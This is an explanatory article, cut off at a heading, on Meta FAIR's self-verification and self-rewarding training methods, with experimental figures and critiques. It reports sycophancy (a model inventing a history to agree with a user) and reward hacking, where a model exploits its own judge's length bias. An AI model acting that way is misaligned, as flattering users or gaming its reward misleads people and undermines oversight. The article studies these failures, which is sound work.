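# Self-Rewarding Language Models and related alignment research at Meta FAIR

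## Background and the methods of 2023: Chain-of-Verification and System 2 Attention

From 2023 on, a group around Jason Weston at Meta published a series of methods by which a language model checks, judges and trains itself. In the best known of these, self-rewarding training, introduced in January 2024, the model grades its own responses and learns from the grades. The group works at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), whose founding director, Yann LeCun, joined Facebook in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025). Weston's Meta AI profile page lists him as a research scientist in New York and a visiting research professor at New York University (NYU). *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta and NYU as affiliations. Its seven authors include Weston and two other frequent contributors to the series, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jing Xu.

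A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prompting steers the model with an instruction, often with a few worked examples ("few-shot" prompting, or "zero-shot" if there are none), without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour its developers want.

The usual way to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to one prompt, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old (the example in Yuan and colleagues' conference slides). A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. In the standard recipe described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce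 responses that get high scores from it. An ordinary language model can also score responses if it is prompted with a question, a response and a marking scheme. A model used this way is called a judge.

Collecting human comparisons takes money and time, and the comparisons are only as reliable as the annotator's ability to tell a good response from a bad one. Most people can pick the better explanation of the moon landing for a child, but far fewer can spot the flaw in a long proof or a wrong date in the life of an obscure botanist. For models to improve beyond what annotators can judge, the feedback has to come from another source, and the cheapest candidate is the model itself. That only works if a model can recognise errors it has just made. The group's two methods of 2023 tested this by prompting alone.

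### Chain-of-Verification

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. The largest models of 2023 still produced many, especially about people and things rarely mentioned in their training text. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed having the model fact-check its own draft. Their method, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), has four steps, and the same model carries out all of them using different prompts, without a search engine or other outside source. The paper's example is a request to name some politicians born in New York, which ChatGPT got wrong.

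1. Draft. The model answers as usual. Its list starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Plan. From the request and the draft, the model writes questions that would expose mistakes: Clinton's place of birth, Trump's, and so on down the list.
3. Answer. The model gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise. The model rewrites the list in the light of these answers. Clinton and Bloomberg drop out, and the list now starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

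The case for having a model check its own answers rests on tests of Llama 65B, an open model that Meta had released earlier in 2023. When researchers asked Llama to list people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When they asked about each name individually, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. So the model often had enough knowledge to reject a name it had just given. This is plausibly because making a list requires the model to search its memory by birthplace, while a question about one person starts from the name.

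The draft can also cause errors, because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context (the prompt and the text generated so far). A model that has just written that Clinton was born in New York is more likely to write it again. The variants of CoVe differ in how far they shield step three from the draft. In the joint version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in a single prompt that includes the draft. The two-step version answers the questions in a new prompt that omits the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so that the answers cannot influence one another either. This takes many more calls to the model, though they can run in parallel. Factor+revise adds a further prompt for each question, in which the model checks whether the draft and the new answer agree.

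Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the variants on several tasks. One was a set of 56 list questions built from the Wikidata database, scored by precision, the share of the names given that are correct. Another was writing short biographies, scored by FactScore, the percentage of a biography's individual claims that an automatic checker with access to reference texts finds correct.

| Llama 65B with | What the model sees when it answers the check questions | Wikidata precision | Biography FactScore | Facts per biography |
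|---|---|---|---|---|
| no verification | – | 0.17 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| joint | draft and all questions | 0.29 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| two-step | all questions | 0.36 | – | – |
| factored | one question | 0.32 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| factor+revise | one question, with a later cross-check against the draft | – | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped in both tests. The ranking of the two-step and factored versions means little on 56 questions. On a harder set of 55 category questions (such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids endemic to Vietnam), they scored about the same, 0.21 and 0.22, compared with 0.12 without verification. The largest gain in the biographies came from the explicit cross-check, in which the model sees its draft again, but only after it has answered independently.

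A cross-check can flag a correct statement if its question is about a different event. Chain-of-Verification gives an example in which a draft sentence mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845 and the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. It treats the answer, 1836, as exposing an inconsistency, although both dates are correct for their respective events.

Some of the gain in precision came from shorter answers. On the Wikidata questions, wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The average answer shrank from three or four names to about one, and that one was still more likely to be wrong than right. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, but the two FactScores imply that they kept roughly nine correct facts while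 the number of incorrect ones halved. On MultiSpanQA, a set of 418 short questions with several answers each, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall (the share of the right answers that the model found) rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so there was no real trade-off between them.

The FactScore of 71.4 also beat ChatGPT's 58.7 and the 61.6 of Perplexity AI, a product that looks facts up. But ChatGPT's biographies held about 35 facts and Perplexity's about 41, so a reader would have learned more true facts from either. Perplexity also stayed ahead on the rarest facts. However, when the researchers cut one wordy model's output to ten sentences, its score barely changed (from 41.3 to 42.7), so brevity alone does not produce a high FactScore.

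In a smaller comparison that mattered for later work, open check questions did better than yes/no questions, with a precision of 0.22 against 0.19 on the category lists. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed, true or false. A claim in the prompt seems to bias the answer towards agreeing with it, even when the prompt only asks about it.

### System 2 Attention

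Language models tend to agree with opinions the user expresses, which is called sycophancy. Two months after Chain-of-Verification, *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) treated sycophancy as one case of a broader weakness in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) weighs the parts of its context as it predicts the next token. These weights are soft, meaning that even irrelevant passages get some weight, and repeated words tend to get too much. In the paper's opening example, three models were asked where Sam Liccardo, a former mayor of San Jose, was born. They answered Saratoga when the question followed a few sentences about the parks of Saratoga, California, and Sunnyvale when those sentences were about Sunnyvale instead.

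Normally a model takes a context x and draws a response y from it, which Weston and Sukhbaatar write as y ~ LLM(x). System 2 Attention (S2A) puts another step in front:

x′ ~ S2A(x)

y ~ LLM(x′)

In the first line, the model rewrites the context, following a prompt to extract the part free of the user's opinion and state the question separately. S2A(x) is just a call to the same model with this instruction wrapped around x. In the second line, the model answers from x′ alone. The name System 2 Attention comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

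In one test prompt, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and guesses Johnny Depp, but says they aren't sure. Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, congratulated the user and made up a history of Depp playing guitar in the band. With System 2 Attention, the model first reduced the prompt to the question alone, then correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

On 200 questions with such remarks attached, Llama-2-70B-chat gave the right answer 62.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored each response against the known answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct. With the opinions removed by hand, the same model reached 82.0%, which serves as a practical ceiling. With S2A, it reached 80.3%. Adding a line that asked for an unbiased answer, without rewriting the prompt, raised accuracy only to 71.7%. That average overstates the benefit, because the model with the extra line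 was right just 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer, compared with 82% when there was no opinion.

In another variant, the researchers gave the model the cleaned text but left the original in view, and accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 74.5%. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that attention must be hard, or all-or-nothing, to exclude a misleading passage. With 200 questions, each percentage has a sampling error of about three points, so the difference between 80.3% and 82.0% is noise, and the 5.8-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The finding agrees with CoVe, whose joint version also left the contaminating text in view and did worse.

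Irrelevant text also caused errors in maths problems. The test set GSM-IC takes 100 school maths problems and inserts one irrelevant sentence into each. In a problem about Mary's candy, the added sentence says that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1000 in its equation and answered 328 pieces instead of 25. When the added sentence was on the topic of the problem, S2A raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

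In a third experiment, the model commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, and GPT-4 rated how neutral the comments were. S2A scored 3.82 out of 5, the plain prompt 2.23 and the prompt without the user's remark 3.0. These results are harder to interpret because the scores measure only how neutral the tone is, and a bad argument deserves a negative comment.

Weston and Sukhbaatar hold that a model's tendency to agree with opinions in the prompt is inherent in how transformers attend to text. Another explanation is that RLHF teaches models to agree with people if those who rank responses like being told they are right. Deleting the opinion from the prompt would help in either case, so the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is correct.

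### Withholding text: later evidence

Both methods keep the model from seeing text that would bias it, which is its own draft in Chain-of-Verification and the user's opinion in System 2 Attention. Research from 2026 mostly supports the idea that the mere presence of such text does harm. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined simple arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant but related information and found that wrong answers were associated with far more attention to the padding than right ones.

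*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) comes closer to Weston and Sukhbaatar's claim. It studies models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. Just before the second answer, a small set of attention heads (the units that compute attention) attend more to the user's objection and less to the earlier context. Intervening on those heads reduced the reversals. The authors treat the attention patterns as a diagnostic correlation, not a full account of how the model decides. The paper also does not establish whether training produced the pattern.

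A small amount of misleading text can cause much of the harm. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 87.0% of factual questions correctly when a context of 128,000 tokens held only easily dismissed filler. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the filler was replaced with hard distractors, and to 62.5% when four fifths was replaced. A filter that removes most of the misleading text may therefore recover less accuracy than one would hope. *Back to the Question* (2026) applies S2A's central contrast to images. In one condition the model picks the relevant image and has to ignore the rest, and in another the researchers delete the rest. Without either intervention, accuracy fell on every benchmark for all three models as the number of distracting images rose from zero to five.

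Neither method gives the model new knowledge. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge this about CoVe, and they expected that using a search engine in step three would help further. The wider literature on self-correction supports their view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that audit software for security holes, describes the findings as contested: self-feedback improves some tasks, but without outside feedback models generally fail to correct their reasoning and may make it worse. Its procedure applies CoVe's independent checking to the warnings of a code-analysis tool, using the code itself as the reference. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) found that a model did better when it answered, commented on its answer and then decided, but the model had access to the relevant passages at every stage.

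Later work has used CoVe mainly as a component and a point of comparison. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the factored version to mathematics as a baseline because that version stops the model from repeating its original reasoning. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models, rather than prompting them, to verify facts as part of their reasoning. It reports that the methods used for comparison reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining, which also removed many correct ones. CoVe had already lost correct answers in its Wikidata list results. The trained models lost few.

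Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, found that CoVe made most of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested slightly more inventive. They had expected suppressing hallucination to have the opposite effect. In programming tasks, the share of techniques absent from human solutions rose by up to about 12.5% for the smallest Llama and by 2 to 4% for two mid-sized models, while Mistral 7B stayed near its baseline. The models' ability to solve the problem within the rules hardly changed. The researchers did not measure whether CoVe reduced hallucination in these models.

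Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this has not obviously made procedures such as Chain-of-Verification redundant for factual accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual benchmarks. The cause is unsettled because Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, found no comparison under matched conditions that establishes that a specific intervention improves reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts.

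### Distilling the procedures into the model

The other limit is the extra computation both methods need. CoVe calls the model several times for every answer, and S2A must copy out the useful part of the context before starting on the question, which takes a lot of computation when that part is long. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested in 2023 that one could train the model to give the improved answer directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* with S2A and three other procedures, but not CoVe.

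Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a large one, but here Llama-2-70B-chat is both teacher and student. The researchers ran the slow procedure on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to produce the final answer directly from the original question. Instead of having people mark the answers, they relied on consistency. For S2A, they sampled 20 answers to each question, had the model compose the majority answer from them, and used that as the training target.

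On 350 questions with a biasing remark, the plain model scored 51.6%, S2A 76.0% and the distilled model 81.3%. Their outputs averaged 165, 147 and 56 tokens, respectively. On questions without bias, S2A lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%, while the distilled model raised it to 78.6%. There were only 50 of these questions, and the training and test questions came from the same collection, so the 78.6% figure deserves particular caution.

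Distillation did not work for step-by-step reasoning in mathematics. Llama solved 52.8% of a set of school problems when it wrote out its working, but only 7.1% after it was trained to give the answer alone. This may be partly because only 56.8% of the majority answers it was trained on were correct. But even before this training, the model solved only 7.6% without its working, which suggests that these problems need the intermediate steps.

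Branch-Solve-Merge, a procedure for judging responses, distilled most strikingly. A model lists criteria for a good response, scores each response on every criterion separately, and averages the scores. Yu and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two responses, because judges often favour a response for its position. On held-out data from the collection it had trained on, the distilled judge agreed with human preferences 58.4% of the time, against 49.1% for the full procedure and 44.7% for GPT-4 answering directly. It used four tokens per verdict, compared with about 2,100 for the full procedure. On a benchmark from a different source, it reached 72.4%, ahead of GPT-4 answering directly (68.1%) and just behind GPT-4 when it reasoned first (73.8%).

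## Self-Rewarding Language Models, January 2024

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses one model both to answer prompts (as the actor) and to score its own answers (as the judge), whereas the distilled Branch-Solve-Merge model was only a judge. Every round of training changes the model in both roles.

In standard RLHF, the reward model is frozen, so it does not improve during training. Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that could. Because judging is itself a task set by a prompt, they expected a model that gets better at following instructions to get better at judging too. The better judge would then select better training data for the next round. They also expected these gains to taper off eventually.

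Researchers had already used models in place of humans to judge responses. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model pick the less harmful of two responses according to a short list of written principles. They trained a separate preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then kept it fixed while using it to train the assistant.

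Two other ingredients, instruction backtranslation and iterative DPO, came from Weston's own group. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write an instruction for each of 502,133 passages of web text and rate the resulting pairs on a five-point scale. Training on the roughly 42,000 best pairs helped, while training on unfiltered ones did not. The model was already choosing its own training data, but people had written the responses. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, which introduced iterative DPO, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a model write four responses to each prompt. A fixed external reward model picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on these pairs. This second round of training raised its win rate over an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%. Self-rewarding keeps this loop but replaces the external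 reward model with the model being trained.

### The algorithm

Self-Rewarding Language Models starts with Llama 2 70B, a base model that has not been trained as an assistant. The human input comes from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked responses to prompts. The researchers took 3,200 top-ranked responses from it to teach the model to answer prompts, and used it to build 1,630 further examples to teach the model to judge responses.

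Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or reasons, so to create the judging examples, the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 responses write a justification and a score for each ranked response. They kept these judgments only where the scores put the responses in the same order as the human annotators had. They also discarded some of the judgments with the most common score, 4. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 3,200 responses and the remaining judgments produced the first model, M1.

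1. Llama-2-70B-chat writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The current model writes four different responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5 three times. The average counts, because a single score varies from one attempt to the next.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), and the result is the next model.

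Training M1 on 3,964 preference pairs it had generated produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 of its own pairs produced M3. The paper counts M1, M2 and M3 as three iterations, but M1 learned only from the seed data, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice.

The judge scores each response out of five by adding up points. A response earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the basics in a useful way. It earns a fourth if it is comprehensive, well organised and reads as the work of an AI assistant, and a fifth if it fits the question exactly, has no padding and reflects expert knowledge. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total.

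The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of the scoring prompt. The prompt used for instruction backtranslation described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. With that prompt, a model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 responses ordered 26.6% of response pairs as people had, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings. With the additive prompt, the same model ordered 65.1% of pairs as people had.

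None of the five points requires the response to be true. "Expert knowledge" comes closest, but the judge can check the response only against its own memory, since it can't run the web searches the prompt calls for. A fluent hallucination of the kind that Chain-of-Verification was meant to catch could therefore score a 5.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep basil alive indoors over the winter?" and the scores, which are invented here, come out like this:

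| Response | Three scores | Average | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: light, watering and pruning, in order | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | chosen |
| B: the same advice in one dense paragraph | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | none |
| C: watering only | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | none |
| D: a history of basil with one tip at the end | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | rejected |

The model trains only on the preference for A over D, not on the scores themselves, so training would be the same if A had averaged 3 and D 2.

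### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training makes smaller) is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

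The formula comes from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. For any reward function r, the model that best meets this goal satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, leaving only the difference between their rewards inside σ. The model's own probabilities define these rewards, and σ converts their difference into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences.

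Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.1. Before the first update the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training, response A has become four times as probable as under the reference and response D half as probable. Then:

- chosen term: 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139
- rejected term: 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069
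- difference: 0.139 − (−0.069) = 0.208
- loss: −log σ(0.208) = −log 0.552 = 0.595

The loss has dropped only a little, so training keeps raising the ratio for A relative to the ratio for D. For σ to reach 0.9, A's ratio would have to be about 3.5 billion times D's. Small changes per token can produce a difference that large, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a response of 300 tokens, making each one about 8% more probable would be enough.

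The rejected responses were essential. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses that the model had scored 5 out of 5, with no rejected ones, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The judging examples also mattered, because without them the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. That left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models improved far less.

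### Results

The headline results come from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with 805 prompts. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo then judges the two responses by estimating the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model equal to GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. In MT-Bench, the other main test, GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. The baseline in the table is Llama 2 fine-tuned on only the 3,200 responses.

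| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean response length on AlpacaEval (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

M3 finished ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), and slightly behind the March version (22.07%). It also beat Llama-2-70B-chat (13.87%), which Meta had built from the same base model using 1.4 million annotated examples, by Li and colleagues' count.

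The researchers also had GPT-4 compare their models directly on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and they counted a tie if its verdict changed with the order. M1 won 30.5% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30.9%, so learning to judge had not made it worse at answering. M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%.

Gains in maths and reasoning were small. On the reasoning questions of MT-Bench, M3 scored 4.80, still below the baseline's 5.30. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Open Assistant prompts contain too little reasoning, and that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The second explanation is consistent with having the model judge its own answers, since a model that can't solve a problem has little basis for preferring the correct solution.

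M3 did worse than M1 on seven of nine standard benchmarks, which score answers against a key. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems. It stayed at 69.3–69.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* describes performance as roughly maintained and notes that the training prompts had little to do with these tasks. Several of the benchmarks also measure which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability, which is far from what the training rewards. Even so, the scores that depended on a language model's judgement rose, while most of the others fell.

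### Whether the judge improved

The researchers claimed that their method, unlike earlier iterative training, improves the judge along with the actor. They tested this by comparing each model's scores with human rankings from a held-out part of Open Assistant.

| Agreement with human rankings | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
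| Prompts with the whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Responses scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

On the first measure, 13.6 points of the 16.6-point gain came from the 1,630 judging examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings. Self-training added the other three points. In the last iteration, one of the five measures did not change and another fell. The test set is also small, with 541 examples covering only about 190 prompts, so the rise in identical rankings from 13.1% to 14.3% amounts to about two prompts.

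The two correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, are more favourable to the claim because they rose more through self-training than through the human-derived examples. But they are surprisingly low for a judge that gets 80% of pairs right. Without ties, that accuracy would imply a Kendall correlation of around 0.6. The treatment of tied scores may explain the gap. Overall, the five measures suggest a modest improvement, most of it in the first round of self-training.

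Yuan and colleagues note that the model's judging improved without any new judging examples. They attribute this to its general progress in following instructions, which is the transfer they had hoped for. But they did not test whether the improved judge made any difference to the actor. M1 scored the responses that trained M2, and M2 scored those that trained M3, so a test would require training a second version of M3 on pairs scored by M1. The comparison matters because Xu and colleagues had already found that a second iteration helps even when the reward model never changes.

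### Length and other weaknesses

Between M1 and M3, the average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer responses regardless of quality, a tendency called length bias. People may also have this bias. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, just below the 65.7% for a single human annotator.

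*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, April 2024) showed how much answer length can distort a win rate by telling models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 23.2% when asked for as much detail as possible. Its new score was higher than M3's, and the gain was larger than that from either round of self-training.

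Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction, the length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the tested model's identity, the difference in answer length and the prompt's difficulty, then set the length difference to zero. With this correction, the June GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose to 30.2%, and Claude 2, at 1,069 characters, rose to 28.2%. Two open models with answers about as long as M3's lost 3.5 and 4.9 percentage points. M3 would probably not have led Claude 2 and the June GPT-4 after the correction.

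Longer answers can be better, and M3's win rate rose even on prompts that call for a short reply, but GPT-4 judged those answers too. If the judges used in training and evaluation are both biased toward length, the evaluation can't separate quality from length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed and that using language models both to train and to evaluate needs deeper analysis. They leave open whether reward hacking occurs in their framework. Six months later, the group's *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributed a "length explosion" to the judge's length bias.

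The human evaluation, meant as a check on GPT-4's judgments, also found that each iteration had a larger advantage over the baseline than the one before. But it used only 50 prompts, and the evaluators were the paper's own authors. Three of them compared each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. Hiding the models' names does not remove length bias, and the length of M3's responses may have revealed their source.

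The training was less self-contained than the name suggests, because it also relied on two other models. Every 200 steps the researchers saved a version of the model and used Claude 2 to compare its answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous version, which helped them decide when to stop training. Llama-2-70B-chat, which had been trained on human preferences, wrote the new training prompts. The researchers say they used it to save time and that prompts would ideally come from real users. In a check of 30 cases, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts themselves, though M2 and M3 tended to go on and answer them. Neither outside model scored the responses used in the preference pairs, so the rewards came from the model itself.

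Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting, did not know how the effect would change with more rounds or other models, and did no safety evaluation. They suggest prompting the judge to score safety specifically, and hope that as judging improves, later iterations could catch dangerous responses that earlier ones missed. This depends on the judge getting better at recognising harm, but the evidence of improvement is a gain of three percentage points in agreement with rankings of general quality. If the judge failed to recognise some kind of harm, it would give responses containing it high scores, and the next model would learn to produce more of them.

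## Meta-Rewarding, July 2024, and the group's later work

In self-rewarding training, any improvement in the model's judging after it trained on the seed data was a side effect of learning to answer. In July 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* identified this as a major limitation. If the judge doesn't improve along with the actor, the gains soon level off, or the actor starts to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Four of the paper's eight authors, including Weston and Sukhbaatar, had also worked on self-rewarding.

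"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" gives the model a third role, meta-judge, in addition to writing responses and judging them. As meta-judge, the model compares two of its own judgments of the same response and picks the one that applies the marking scheme more accurately. The preferred judgments then become training data for its role as judge.

### Training the judge

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier paper. They then ran four iterations, each with 5,000 prompts that Llama-2-70B-chat had written for that paper.

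1. The actor writes seven responses to each prompt, 35,000 in total.
2. The judge scores each response 11 times on the same five-point scale, and the scores are averaged.
3. The average scores and the lengths of the responses determine one preference pair of responses per prompt.
4. For each prompt, the researchers also take the response whose 11 scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain. The meta-judge compares the judgments of this response two at a time.
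5. The judgments that do best and worst in these comparisons form a preference pair of judgments.
6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, so a single prompt can take 110 comparisons. To offset position bias, the researchers also give less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time, a win in the first position would count as 0.4 and a win in the second as 0.6.

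The weighted results then become Elo scores, a kind of rating familiar from chess. Each judgment m gets a rating ε, chosen so that the ratings best explain the results under the rule

P(m beats n) = σ(ε_m − ε_n)

Here σ is the same function as in DPO, so a judgment rated one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

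### The length-control rule

Self-rewarding had picked its pairs by score alone. The new rule treats responses with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. A parameter ρ sets how wide the two groups are. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, then:

- the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least (1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min
- the rejected response is the longest one scoring at most (1 − ρ)S_min + ρS_max

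Suppose ρ = 0.4 and the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8. The upper threshold is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.40, and the lower one is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.20. With seven invented responses, the rule works like this:

| Average score | Length (characters) | Use with ρ = 0 | Use with ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2,600 | chosen | – |
| 4.6 | 1,900 | – | – |
| 4.4 | 1,500 | – | chosen |
| 4.3 | 1,200 | – | – |
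| 4.2 | 2,400 | – | rejected |
| 4.0 | 1,700 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 900 | rejected | – |

The rule makes the shorter response the chosen one, so this pair no longer teaches the model to write more. But the rule also shrinks the score difference from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes the pair a weaker signal of quality.

### Results

The main baseline is self-rewarding training on the same model, with the same length-control rule but no meta-judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions that GPT-4 also judges.

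| | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Iteration 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Iteration 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
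| Iteration 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The final model's responses averaged 2,003 characters, only about 100 more than the original model's, so the length explosion did not recur. Its win rate was slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, a similar iterative method whose external reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. Mathematics was one of the categories that improved only slightly, as in the 2024 self-rewarding experiments.

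Self-rewarding leveled off in the fourth iteration, as the researchers had predicted. But most of the difference between the two methods also appeared in that iteration, when the judge was no longer being trained. After three iterations, they were only 0.6 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the baseline's best score was 28.2% (95% confidence interval 26.2 to 30.1), and Meta-Rewarding's was 29.1% (26.8 to 31.2). These intervals overlap, so there is little evidence that Meta-Rewarding does better on the harder questions.

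The two methods also used different values of ρ. Meta-Rewarding used 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4 in its four iterations, while the baseline used 0 in the first three and 0.1 in the fourth. Raising the baseline's last value to 0.3 barely changed its length-controlled win rate (35.8%), but the researchers did not report a baseline with the stronger setting in the second and third iterations. Some of the four-point lead could therefore come from length control rather than the meta-judge.

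### Whether the judge improved

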